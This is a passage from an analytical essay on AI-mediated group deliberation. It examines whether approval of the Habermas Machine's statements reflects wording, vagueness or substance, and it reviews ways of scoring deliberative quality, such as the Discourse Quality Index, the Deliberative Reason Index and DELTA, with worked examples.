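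It is unclear how much of the 56% preference for the Habermas Machine's statements came from their wording. Participants knew in general that an algorithm produced the statements, but Tessler and colleagues do not specify in their main article how they labelled the two texts when one came from a person. Even without labels, some participants may have recognised the machine's style, as nearly all of Cun and colleagues' readers did. The 56% figure would understate the text's own appeal if they marked it down for coming from a machine, and overstate it if they trusted a machine to be neutral. Hazra and colleagues found that the gap in editing closed once people knew the source, mainly because they edited the human abstracts less, so disclosure can also make readers more lenient towards human writing.

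An AI penalty can also distort approval ratings because only people who take part give them. If organisers invited 100 people to a discussion run by an AI, 30 might decline because of the AI, and 56 of the other 70 (80%) might approve of the result. With human mediators, 90 might come and 63 of them (70%) might approve. The AI would get the higher approval score even though fewer people approved. These figures are invented, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured stated interest rather than attendance. But studies that recruit people for paid online sessions with an algorithm probably lose some of the sceptics before collecting any ratings.

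### Clear writing is part of the job

Defenders of AI mediation can accept much of this and reply that good wording is part of a mediator's job, which is to put a group's position into words its members recognise. If five people hold compatible views but can't tell because each has expressed them badly, a clear statement shows them that they agree. Their agreement is still about the substance, even though it depends on the wording.

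Clear language also lets more people take part. Sharoff describes iDem, an EU-funded project that uses language models to simplify official texts for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. Its researchers judged that at least 92% of the sentences in a set of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. In one of the project's examples, the original text gives life expectancy at birth in Scotland as 76.8 years for males and 81.0 for females. In the simplified version, babies born there "were expected to live" 77 years if they were boys and 81 if they were girls. A reader who couldn't follow the original has no real opinion of it, so a higher rating for the simplified version would reflect a better measure of approval as well as a better text.

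The example also shows why wording and content are hard to separate. The simpler sentence rounds 76.8 up to 77 and replaces a technical term with an explanation of it. Both changes are sensible, but they slightly alter what the sentence claims. In a statement about values, a similarly small edit could change "most of us" to "we".

The reply is good, but it covers only wording that helps people understand, and such wording should not raise everybody's rating. Suppose a clumsy statement leaves members unsure whether it would lower the voting age for council elections or for all elections, and a clearer version specifies council elections only. A member who wants the change everywhere may now like it less, and one who feared a change to national elections may like it more. Clarity makes ratings follow people's actual views more closely, whereas wording that simply pleases people would raise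 the ratings of supporters and opponents alike.

Researchers could look for this difference in existing ratings by checking whether members' opinions before the session predict their ratings of the machine's statements better than their ratings of the human mediator's. If they do, clarity probably accounts for some of the preference, but if the machine's statements score a little higher with everyone, charm is the more likely explanation.

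The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues suggests that a human facilitator edit the machine's draft before the group sees it. The machine would supply the clear prose, and the facilitator, having listened to the members, would be responsible for the content. Hazra and colleagues' results suggest that a facilitator may leave a readable draft alone even when it needs changing.

### Separating wording from content

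A direct experiment would start with a human mediator's statement and the machine's statement for the same group. An editor would list the recommendations, reasons and acknowledged objections in each. Writers would then turn each list into two new statements of equal length, one in the plain style of the amateur mediators and one in the machine's style, giving four statements per group. All four would be rewrites, so the rewriting itself couldn't favour one side.

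A second editor, who had not seen the lists, would try to reconstruct them from the finished texts. If the lists from two versions of the same content differed, the researchers would discard both versions. This check matters most for tone, because wording that seems stylistic can also carry content. For example, "While some of us have reservations" indicates that the group is divided, so it should appear in both versions or in neither.

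The members, rather than outside readers, would then rate the four statements without labels. The percentages below are invented and show the share of members who would agree with each statement under two explanations.

| Content from | Wording in the style of | If wording explains the preference | If content explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 60% | 60% |
| Person | Machine | 68% | 62% |
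| Machine | Person | 62% | 68% |
| Machine | Machine | 70% | 70% |

The top and bottom rows are the same under both explanations. They correspond to the comparison that Tessler and colleagues ran, so the 56% can't show which explanation is right. The two middle rows add the new information. If agreement rose only in the bottom row, wording and content would be effective only in combination, which might happen if the machine's compromises were too intricate to follow in clumsy prose.

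The experiment would need about 550 ratings for each style to reliably detect an eight-point effect of wording, and somewhat more because ratings from members of the same group are correlated. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more.

Two additions would make the results more useful. First, the researchers could show some groups correct labels and others swapped ones, as Haverals and Martin did, to measure the AI penalty on group statements rather than on stories or descriptions. Second, after each rating, they could ask members what the council would have to do if it adopted the statement. More accurate answers after reading the machine's wording would mean that people preferred it partly because they understood it better, while no improvement would mean that the extra approval was for the prose.

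## Whether vague statements win more agreement

Suppose the voting-age group receives the statement "Young people should have a proper say in local decisions", and all five members agree with it. One wants votes at 16, another an advisory panel of pupils, and a third thinks the council already listens enough. The approval score is perfect, but the council still doesn't know what the group wants it to do.

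Many group statements may win approval because they leave open what would follow from them, so people agree to the wording without agreeing to a policy. Ambiguity here means the degree to which readers disagree about what a statement implies in concrete cases, so even a clearly written statement can be ambiguous.

### Why vagueness might pay

Politicians have long had a reputation for winning votes by being vague, and experiments give some support to the idea that this works. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, varied how precisely candidates stated their positions. On average, imprecision did not repel voters and may have attracted them. In contests without party labels, the voters most drawn to vague candidates were those comfortable with risk and those unsure of their own policy preferences. Unsure participants may be common in AI-mediated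 deliberation, where people often have only a few minutes to form a view. Later experiments on parties have had mixed results, and vagueness can backfire when a rival openly takes the voter's side.

The way shared support is calculated is another reason for suspicion. Fish and colleagues give an example with two people, whose scores measure how well each statement captures their view.

| Statement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total |
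|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to person 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Specific to person 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Less specific | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A rule that picks one statement will choose the less specific one, whether it adds the two people's scores or uses only the lower one. Allowing two statements doesn't change this if the rule adds up each person's scores for both, because two less specific statements give each person a total of 4, while the two specific ones give each person 3. Fish and colleagues write that summing in this way would produce "vague, inoffensive statements", so their method instead measures how well a single statement represents each person.

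The scores alone don't show that the winner is vague, because a real compromise could also get 2 from each person. For example, both sides might half like a specific policy of letting 16-year-olds vote in council elections only. Any statement with the same scores would do equally well, and being vague is an easy way to get them.

*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) also warns that systems that use language models to promote bridging content might end up favouring material that is generic and widely liked but has little substance. The scoring rubric in *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may have high support but low quality.

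Tessler and colleagues, who designed the Habermas Machine, raise a similar worry about it in their 2026 paper. They write that extending it to large groups and optimising for endorsement "might lead to short, bland statements that say little of substance." They found its statements informative in groups of up to five, but say that this may not hold for larger and more diverse groups. Results from Bakker and colleagues in 2022 support the finding for small groups. Members whose opinions the researchers left out agreed less with the statements, and platitudes should have pleased those members as much as anyone else.

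The effect of group size depends on the scoring rule. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of accepting a commitment, independently of everyone else. The chance that everyone accepts it is 59% in a group of five, but about 1 in 38,000 in a group of 100. A system scored on unanimity would therefore have to remove almost every commitment from the large group's statement. Group size would not matter if the system were scored on average acceptance, which is 90% in both groups.

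Majority comparisons, which the Habermas Machine uses, can even favour detail. If 60% of members prefer a draft with a firm commitment over a vaguer one, the firm draft wins. This gives some protection against bland statements, but it overrides the preference of the other 40%.

Tessler and colleagues suggest handling large groups in stages, though they say the approach still needs testing. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then combine the statements ten at a time until one remained. Residents could inspect the statements at every level and see where a detail had disappeared. But details might still be lost, since each merger gives the machine another chance to drop whatever some tables disliked.

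### Agreement that leaves details open

Leaving details open can also be a sound way to cooperate. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) describes "incompletely theorized agreements", which let people act together without settling their deeper disputes. For example, people who all favour racial equality may disagree about affirmative action. Eastern European countries adopted constitutions with abstract provisions whose meaning people were bound to dispute. Legislators have often been able to create regulatory agencies only by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable". In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein calls agreements on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" crucial to making constitutions.

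*Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends this approach for AI policy, so that people concerned with near-term problems and people concerned with long-term ones can work together. It recommends setting a theoretical disagreement aside when the disagreement looks intractable and there is an urgent practical problem. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders met both conditions when they called for a ceasefire. A paid online group discussing the voting age has no such urgent problem, so it has less justification for stopping at a general phrase.

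The peacebuilders' demand for a ceasefire was also quite specific. They could disagree about the history of the conflict and still know what a ceasefire required. Sunstein is most interested in agreements like this, which settle what to do but leave the reasons open. People can support the same rule protecting endangered species, and apply it in the same way, whether they feel a duty to nature, value ecological stability or think an obscure species might yield a medicine.

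Sunstein acknowledges a drawback of an agreement that leaves the consequences open, which is that others who were not parties to it must settle much of what it means. A council officer might do this for a group statement. For a chatbot's constitution, the model that applies the principles during training largely determines what they mean, including what counts as respect when members of the public have approved "AI should be respectful".

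*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats a set of rules for AI as ambiguous to the extent that reasonable interpreters disagree about whether an action complies. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, by Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, cites a 2026 study by Clifford and others in which interpreters of the same AI constitution agreed only 73% of the time.

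### Measuring ambiguity by its consequences

Dong and colleagues propose a measure called DELTA, which needs a policy, a set of concrete cases and a varied group of raters. For every case, each rater answers yes or no to whether the policy permits it and whether the policy prohibits it. The researchers instructed human raters to apply the policy like a referee, whatever they thought of it.

The judgement is 1 if the rater says that the policy permits the case and doesn't prohibit it, 0 if the rater says the reverse, and 0.5 if the two answers don't settle the matter. For example, the rule "students cannot use AI for their homework" doesn't clearly permit or prohibit a student using AI to quiz herself on the course.

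If x is the raters' mean judgement on a case, their disagreement is 4x(1 − x). The chance that two raters drawn at random give conflicting verdicts is 2x(1 − x), which is never more than one half, so doubling it produces a scale from 0 to 1. A policy's DELTA score is its average disagreement across all the cases. Here is how the young people's "proper say" might score, with invented judgements:

| Possible council action | Mean judgement, x | Disagreement, 4x(1 − x) |
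|---|---|---|
| Set up an advisory panel of pupils | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Let 16-year-olds vote in council elections | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Poll pupils before changing school bus routes | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Average (the DELTA score) | | 0.67 |

In the middle row, half of the raters might be sure that the statement supports votes at 16 and the other half sure that it doesn't, or every rater might be unable to tell. Both cases give a mean of 0.5 and the maximum score. Only the first closely fits the suspicion, because people who read their own policy into a text have a reason to support it. Dong and colleagues show how to separate the two mathematically, but their tests of public support use the combined score. A precise statement can also score badly on cases it doesn't address, as "Lower the voting age to 16 for council elections" could on a case about bus routes.

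Judging a text's ambiguity by cases can reveal problems that are missed by asking whether it sounds vague. For example, a rule that new commercial buildings must be net-zero from the day they are finished sounds exact, but it's unclear whether a building complies if the developer buys carbon offsets or a tenant installs a gas boiler. Dong and colleagues wrote one set of policies that sounded precise but should divide readers, and another that sounded loose but should not. Language models asked to rate the ambiguity directly ranked the policies in nearly the reverse of the intended order, while DELTA, which judges by cases, recovered the intended order. The researchers designed this test to expose the weakness of direct ratings, so it doesn't show how often ordinary statements sound more or less precise than they are.

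Human judgements are expensive to collect, so most of the study used simulated raters. GPT-5 generated cases and 30 fictional people with varied interests in each topic, and a lighter model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced their answers. The researchers checked this method on 20 university speech policies, ranging from a narrow ban on incitement to the statement "The university affirms its commitment to truth." Thirty Americans, balanced between Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged each policy against 20 real campus controversies. The simulated scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human ones.

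### What Dong and colleagues found

The researchers expected ambiguity to help statements win agreement by postponing disputes. They tested this on four public Polis discussions by comparing each statement's DELTA score with its bridging support, defined here as the level of agreement in whichever of the two opinion groups agreed less.

| Discussion | Statements compared | Link between ambiguity and bridging support |
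|---|---|---|
| Uber in Taiwan, 2015 | 63 | None found |
| Austrian climate policy, 2022: consumption | 126 | None found |
| Austrian climate policy, 2022: housing | 91 | None found |
| Austrian climate policy, 2022: energy | 133 | Weakly negative in the rankings |

The comparison covers only statements that enough people in both groups had seen. When the researchers varied this minimum, no discussion showed a stable positive link between vagueness and agreement. They suggest that ambiguous proposals may fail to reassure either side about what would happen in practice.

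They also scored the Habermas Machine's winning statements from the virtual citizens' assembly, using 203 rounds in which the group started with at least one member on each side. More ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and correspondingly more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, while disagreeing ratings were about as common. Vagueness seems to have reduced enthusiasm for these statements without winning over opponents.

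These results are evidence against a simple version of the suspicion, in which the vaguer of two statements usually wins more support. They are more credible because they go against the researchers' own hypothesis. But the measure is noisy. If the 0.48 correlation holds for these topics and the errors are random, a true correlation of 0.4 between ambiguity and support would appear as about 0.19. That could easily go undetected in a single discussion with 63 to 133 statements. It would probably have been detected in all four discussions combined, though a true correlation of 0.2 might not have been.

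The figure of 0.48 may not hold elsewhere, since it comes from one subject in one country. The Polis statements were also machine translations from Chinese and German. The simulated raters for the British question about prison numbers included a homeowner in Michigan who worried about her property tax.

The data are also observational, and in the Habermas Machine's case it is unclear whether vagueness reduced strong agreement. The machine may write vaguer statements for groups that are harder to reconcile. Members of those groups would give fewer "strongly agree" ratings whatever they read, so the vagueness could be a result of their division. The vagueness may even have prevented some opposition, if the most divided groups received the vaguest statements and still disagreed with them no more than other groups did.

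An experiment could settle this by giving similar groups either a specific or a vague version of the same statement, matched for length and polish. The people who agreed with each version should then judge the cases themselves, because the suspicion is about supporters and DELTA's raters are outsiders. If supporters disagreed about what a statement permits more than those who rejected it did, they would probably have been agreeing to different policies.

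### What a stronger search might find

Finding no correlation between vagueness and support among existing statements, even with perfect measurement, wouldn't show what a system would write if it tried to maximize approval. Suppose a system can choose from 100 statements, of which 90 are specific and have support spread evenly between 30% and 70%. The other ten are vague. Five are irritating platitudes with 20% support, and five are artfully vague, with 80%. Average support is 50% for both the specific and the vague statements, so vagueness and support are uncorrelated. But a system that picks the most popular statement will always choose a vague one.

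The people who wrote the Polis statements were mostly giving their opinions, and probably few were looking for the wording with the widest appeal. An optimiser might find kinds of vagueness that hardly anyone would think to post. The Habermas Machine does search for wording with wide appeal, but only among a limited number of drafts and for a group of about five. It can fit a fairly detailed compromise to five people, but that may be impossible with a thousand.

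The analysis of the 203 rounds also compares winning statements only with one another, so it can't show whether winners are vaguer than losers. Testing this would be a natural next step, since choosing the top scorer from many drafts favours whatever raises the score. The public data include the losing statements that members saw, so researchers could compare the DELTA scores of winning and losing statements. They could then repeat the comparison with groups of 50 and 500 on the same questions.

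The lost enthusiasm might discourage an optimiser from making statements vaguer, but only if its target measures how strongly members feel. Suppose a vaguer statement turns three ratings of 7 into 5s and leaves two ratings of 3 unchanged. The average falls from 5.4 to 4.2, so a system trained on averages would keep the detail. Three members still at least somewhat agree, so a system trained on that count would favour neither version. If the vaguer wording also moved one opponent from 3 to 5, the count would rise to four and the system would favour the vaguer version.

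### How concrete AI-influenced consensus is

Two other experiments from 2026 looked at how concretely people communicate when AI takes part in a group, and their results suggest different conclusions. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents, paired at random for 40 rounds, describe the same abstract puzzle shape. After each round, partners saw each other's descriptions and how similar the two were.

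Groups with 12.5% AI agents and groups with 75% reached about equally strong consensus, but its content differed. People settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit" where agents were few, while the group settled on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical" where agents were the majority. The share of descriptions using real-world analogies fell from 80% to 5%, and average word concreteness fell from 2.99 to 2.72.

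So a measure of agreement alone would have missed a large change in what the groups agreed on. But the agents were participants rather than mediators, and their task involved no policy. Abstract language also isn't necessarily ambiguous. "Triangle" may identify a shape more exactly than "rabbit" does, and Dong and colleagues found that the average concreteness of a policy's words had little relation to how much human raters disagreed about applying it.

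In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates by pooling information that each member held privately. In some groups, an AI facilitator that didn't know the right answer summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued for alternatives when agreement came too quickly. It sent these messages either to the whole group or to each member in private.

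When the AI addressed the whole group, members made 35% fewer nonspecific contributions, such as saying that a candidate had "many exceptional qualities" without naming any. They also sent 59% more messages agreeing on a choice, so greater agreement and more specific discussion can go together. Of these groups, 56.5% unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without AI.

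However, this facilitator intervened in the discussion and did not write a text for approval. The task also had a correct answer and a bonus for finding it, which gave participants a reason to be specific that they wouldn't have in a dispute about values. The groups whose members received private messages chose correctly just as often, but their nonspecific contributions did not fall significantly, so less vague talk can't fully explain the better decisions.

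## Measuring the reasoning separately from the approval

The job-candidate task has a right answer, but when a question has none, researchers can judge how well a group reasoned only by examining the reasoning itself. Political scientists have ways to do this without asking participants whether they liked the result. The best-known method scores what people say, and a newer one uses a survey to test whether people's conclusions fit their reasons.

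### Scoring what people say

*Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index, which turns Habermas's account of good argument into seven codes. For each speech in a debate, coders score only the parts that make a demand about what should be done. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* uses nearly the same codes for online chat, but replaces the one about interruptions with one about whether people respond to each other.

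Suppose three members of the voting-age group could talk. Ana says that the voting age should be 16 for every election. Ben disagrees with her, because most 16-year-olds live with their parents and would vote as their parents do, so the result wouldn't show what they think themselves. Cara calls this a fair worry. She adds that councils run the buses teenagers use, so teenagers should be able to vote out councillors who cut them, and suggests lowering the age for council elections only. A coder might score them like this:

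| Code | Range | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to others | 0–1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0–3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Content of justification | 0–2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Respect for the groups affected | 0–2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for others' proposals | 0–2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0–3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Attempt at compromise | 0–2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 3 | 6 | 10 |

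Ben gets 2 for justification because he explains how living with parents would affect the vote. Without that link he would get 1, and a second complete argument would earn him 3. Cara gets full marks on counterarguments because she values Ben's point before answering it. She gets 0 for content because she appeals to one group's interests; an appeal to the common good would earn 2. Ana gives no reason but still scores 3 for being neutral and insulting nobody. Cara's total would be the same whether the others welcomed or rejected her compromise, so the index is separate from approval.

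Steenbergen and a co-author tested the codes on a five-hour House of Commons debate in 1998 about women's issues. An MP who argued that separate taxation would give abused women the courage to leave home scored 2 for justification. Another, who asked the government to keep supporting a programme but didn't say why, scored 0. The two coders agreed on 91.5% of their judgements, or 89% if we leave out two codes on which every speech scored the same. They agreed less often on the level of justification, the code closest to reasoning (73%, with a kappa of 0.62).

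Reliable coding doesn't settle what the index measures, as its designers, Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009), acknowledge in *Conclusion and research outlook*. Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out of the index because coders can't observe what a speaker thinks. Scores also don't depend on whether claims are true, so Ben would keep his 2 even if research showed that 16-year-olds vote quite differently from their parents. Bächtiger and Lindell note that research on deliberation has not produced thresholds for high and low quality, so a score is mainly useful for comparing one discussion with another.

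### Testing whether conclusions fit reasons

A more basic complaint is that people can give reasons politely without weighing them. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) object that the Discourse Quality Index rewards good procedure but does not measure whether participants weigh all the relevant considerations. Their alternative, the Deliberative Reason Index, uses private responses instead of what people say to one another. Participants privately sort 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree", then rank a handful of policies. The statements cover values, beliefs and personal experience, which the researchers call considerations.

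The index assumes that in a group with a shared understanding of the issue, two people who see the considerations alike should want similar policies, and two who see them differently should want different ones. For each pair of members i and j, let c(i, j) be the correlation between their answers on considerations, and p(i, j) the correlation between their policy rankings. On a graph with c on one axis and p on the other, perfectly consistent pairs lie on the diagonal line where the two are equal. The distance of a pair from that line is

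d(i, j) = |c(i, j) − p(i, j)| / √2

Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, sets out the remaining steps. Averaging the distances for all the pairs that include a given person yields that person's score, and averaging those yields the group's. The index rises as the average distance falls. It usually lies between 0 and 1, with values near 0 for groups whose answers look random. A simple scale that behaves in this way is 1 − 2 × the average gap between c and p, which this invented example uses:

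| Pair | Policies, before and after | Considerations before | Gap before | Considerations after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | −0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Cara | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ben and Cara | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Average gap | | | 0.7 | | 0.2 |
| Index | | | −0.4 | | 0.6 |

Before the discussion, Ana and Ben gave similar answers on the considerations but wanted very different policies, so something else, perhaps party loyalty, was probably influencing at least one of them. Afterwards, neither had changed their policy preferences and they agreed less about the considerations, but their views on the considerations now fit the policies they wanted. The index rose by a full point, although they would have found it no easier to agree on a group statement.

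A citizens' jury in Queensland considered a road through the Daintree rainforest, with options from paving it to closing it. The jury's score rose from −0.07 to 0.49, and the jurors' policy preferences also converged. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute the low starting score to misleading claims from environmental and development interests, which had polarised people who agreed on a good deal. Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums studied, and the overall effect of taking part was about 0.11. In a study in Uppsala, two groups that deliberated improved, while a control group that only answered the surveys did not.

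The result depends heavily on which statements the survey includes. Flechtner points out that if a survey leaves out considerations that matter to some participants, their preferences can shift for no visible reason. Writing a good set of statements normally takes interviews and a study of the media. For a Swiss citizens' assembly on health costs, Flechtner had a language model draft the statements from a large collection of news articles. This covers far more material than a few interviews could, but what counts as a consideration then depends partly on the model.

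The index also rewards consistency, which a group can achieve while being wrong. Niemeyer and colleagues concede that the score would rise if conformity led people to agree on both considerations and policies. They argue that this didn't happen in their forums, because people answered in private and even pairs who still disagreed moved closer to the line. They also think experts are unlikely to have imposed a framework on people who heard from several sides. That defence would be weaker for the Habermas Machine, where every member reads statements by one author that give both a conclusion and the reasons for it. A persuasive statement could raise the score by giving everyone the same argument.

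### Equal support for worse proposals

*Agora* describes an experiment in which two groups won about equal support with texts of different quality. Its tool asks users to draft a policy, then shows how much support GPT-4.1 predicts it would get from 90 real people, based on interviews with each of them. The researchers asked 44 students to draft policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should prefer domestic applicants, and offered a $50 bonus for the proposals with the most predicted support. Some students could click on each interviewee to hear clips of them explaining their views, while the others saw only how predicted support changed.

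Predicted support started near 50% and ended at roughly 70–75% in both groups. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the quality of each draft with this formula:

Q = V × (S/3 + J/2 + P) / 3

V is 1 for a genuine proposal and 0 for nonsense or an attempt to trick the system. S is specificity, from 0 to 3, and J is justification, from 0 to 2. P is 1 if the text acknowledges another point of view and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers adapted J and P from the Discourse Quality Index.

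Drafts by students who could hear people's reasons averaged 0.46, against 0.35 for drafts by students who could not. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053), so the evidence for it is only suggestive. Nearly four-fifths of the gap comes from P, which averaged 0.59 for students who could hear the reasons and 0.31 for the others. Specificity and justification barely differed between the groups.

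The formula gives P a lot of weight. "The voting age should be 16 for council elections" might get 2 for specificity and nothing for justification, so Q would be 0.22. Adding "although some of us worry that pupils would copy their parents" would raise Q to 0.56. That single clause improves the statement but doesn't answer the worry. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that students who heard people's reasons mentioned opposing views more often, but not that they argued better.

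The interviews reveal more about how the other students won support. Those students described making a statement neutral "by adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". One spoke of "trying to convolute the statement" instead of considering more points of view, and another compared the task to being a data analyst with numbers to maximise. Students who heard the clips also experimented with wording, and one concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". But they more often described changing a policy to meet a particular person's concern, for example by setting a higher minimum wage for first responders.

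If masking had been common, it should have lowered specificity scores, but the two groups had similar averages of 1.57 and 1.68 out of 3. Perhaps only a few students masked their views, or perhaps a statement can include a specific figure even when qualifications obscure its meaning. Ambiguity scores based on concrete cases would be a better test.

A bigger problem is that GPT-4.1 predicted the support for these proposals, and no people voted on them. Its predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions on the two original policies 82% of the time, but this doesn't test how well it predicts reactions to small changes in wording. One student added a subsidy for small businesses and complained that the model "acted like it never existed". If the model overlooks such improvements, equal scores may hide a difference that real people would have noticed. The comparison is also slightly uneven,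 because the quality figures average all of a student's drafts while the 70–75% measures support at the end. With only 44 students, the result is a good reason to repeat the experiment with human voters.

### A better discussion, by the index

The reflection trial of October 2026 was much larger, with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to help them examine their views without arguing for either side. Others considered the same questions alone in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed a policy by text for ten minutes, with no AI present.

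Groups that had reflected with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the Discourse Quality Index than the control groups, which means about 62% of them scored above the median control group. Reflecting alone on the same questions had no detectable effect. This helps to rule out the possibility that the questions simply coached people to score well, since they asked people to imagine an opponent's argument and the index gives points for mentioning opposing arguments.

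The gain was larger (0.38) in groups whose members started on different sides, and close to zero in groups that started on the same side. No single code rose significantly compared with the control groups, so it's unclear which part of the discussion improved. The largest estimates were for justification, compromise and respect for counterarguments.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* describes two participants who strongly opposed live facial recognition by police, rating it 1 out of 7 at the start and the end. One had reflected alone and mostly offered short anecdotes about police misusing cameras, for an average score of 3.80. The other had talked to the chatbot, which asked how a supporter would reason about privacy. In the discussion, this person granted that the technology could help catch criminals and find missing people, and explained why the privacy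 risks still mattered, for a score of 7.40. The researchers picked the pair as an illustration, so the gap isn't typical. But the participants' ratings of the policy alone would have shown no difference between them.

### Whether participants notice

If participants can recognise good reasoning, their own evaluations should rise and fall with the coded scores. The trial was well placed to test this, because the researchers asked everyone afterwards whether they had learned something new, been able to express their views fully, felt heard and respected, and encountered a wide range of perspectives. They do not report the answers, but they do report how participants rated their own understanding and attitudes after the discussion. Those ratings are shown here with the coded scores, all as differences from the control condition in standard deviations.

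| Measure | Reflection with the chatbot | Reflection alone |
|---|---|---|
| Coded discourse quality | +0.31 | +0.05 |
| Feeling prepared to discuss the policy | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Understanding how the policy would work | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| Empathy with opponents | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Understanding opponents' reasons | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Only the first figure in the middle column and the −0.21 in the last column are statistically significant. Coded quality therefore rose without a clear rise in any self-rating, although the estimates for three of the four were positive and the study could have missed a small increase.

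The result is clearer for people who reflected alone, who rated their understanding of the policy lower than the control group did but whose discussions were no worse. In their written reflections, 42% admitted that they didn't know enough about the policy, compared with 22% of those who used the chatbot. These admissions accounted for the whole drop in self-rated understanding measured straight after the reflection. People often overestimate how well they understand a policy until they try to explain it, so a lower rating may be more accurate. If so, researchers who rely on a survey of how well informed people feel could mistake a gain in self-knowledge for a loss of understanding.

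Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that satisfaction can directly conflict with deliberative quality, because people may prefer validation to challenge and agreement to productive disagreement. This is plausible, but they do not measure it. The evidence from *Agora* points the other way on one narrow skill. Students who heard people's reasons rated their understanding of others higher than the other students did (5.60 against 4.72), and their drafts did acknowledge other views more often. The two groups' other self-ratings, including interest and problem-solving, did not differ reliably.

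These are all comparisons of averages between conditions. It would be more informative to know whether the groups with the best discussions were also the ones whose members felt most heard, and the trial data needed to check this already exist. With 391 groups, even a correlation of 0.15 would probably be detectable. The quality ratings from Habermas Machine sessions can't be used instead, because the same people rated both the argument and their agreement with it.

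There is some reason to expect a mismatch between approval and the quality of reasoning. Groups in the trial whose members started on the same side had lower discourse quality overall and strayed off topic more, and their members held more extreme views after the discussion. A mediator would presumably find it easiest to win approval for a statement in these groups.

However, part of their low score comes from the coding. In the trial, any message that didn't mention a counterargument scored 0 on that item, even if nobody had raised one. Steenbergen and colleagues coded the item only when there was a counterargument to answer or the speaker anticipated one. The topic may also have contributed, since about three-quarters of the one-sided groups were discussing the same policy, funding for public broadcasting.

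### Language models as coders

Language models produced the quality scores in both experiments. In the reflection trial, Google's open model Gemma scored more than 10,000 messages three times each. To check these scores, three people independently coded a sample of 108 messages, and the researchers compared their combined scores with Gemma's on the 89 messages that both the coders and Gemma marked as relevant.

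| Code | Correlation with people's scores | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.74 | 61% |
| Attempt at compromise | 0.63 | 52% |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0.49 | 43% |
| Respect for the groups affected | 0.05 | 73% |
| Total | 0.70 | 15% |

Gemma was fairly good at judging justification but very poor at judging respect for groups, even though its scores for respect matched people's 73% of the time. A high match rate can hide poor judgment when nearly every message gets the same score, because matches are then easy and are little evidence of how well the model judges the unusual messages. Some messages are also open to interpretation. One coder might consider Ben's remark that 16-year-olds vote as their parents do neutral, while another might consider it an insult to the teenagers' independence.

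Human coders are not a perfect standard either. Agreement among the three coders on whether a message was relevant was lower (kappa 0.55) than Gemma's agreement with their majority verdict (0.74), though a majority verdict is naturally less noisy than one person's judgment.

In a trial of this size, a shared bias would be more serious than random errors, which tend to cancel out over the many messages in each discussion and would make a real effect look smaller instead of creating a false one. Gemma both scored the messages and ran the chatbot that prepared people for the discussion. If people picked up the chatbot's phrases or its way of setting out an argument, Gemma might have given higher scores to its own style. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also scored every message, and its group totals correlated with Gemma's at 0.88. This is reassuring, but Gemini comes from the same company. The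 human check covered only 36 messages from each condition, far too few to confirm an effect of 0.31. Human coders who don't know which groups used the chatbot could settle the matter by scoring complete discussions.

*Agora* used an even smaller check, comparing Claude with human coders on 12 statements. Claude's overall kappa with the coders was 0.82, but the coders had used the same statements to refine their instructions. The result shows that Claude can follow the rubric on familiar cases, but it does not show how Claude handles a long, evasive draft.

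Models may already be able to apply a broader set of codes. In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, Puschmann (2026) and three co-authors compared several open models and applied the best one to 64,223 German-language comments on X about climate change. They conclude that models can reliably detect emotion and storytelling as well as rationality and civility, even though the signs are often subtle and some categories are rare.

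### Whose idea of good reasoning

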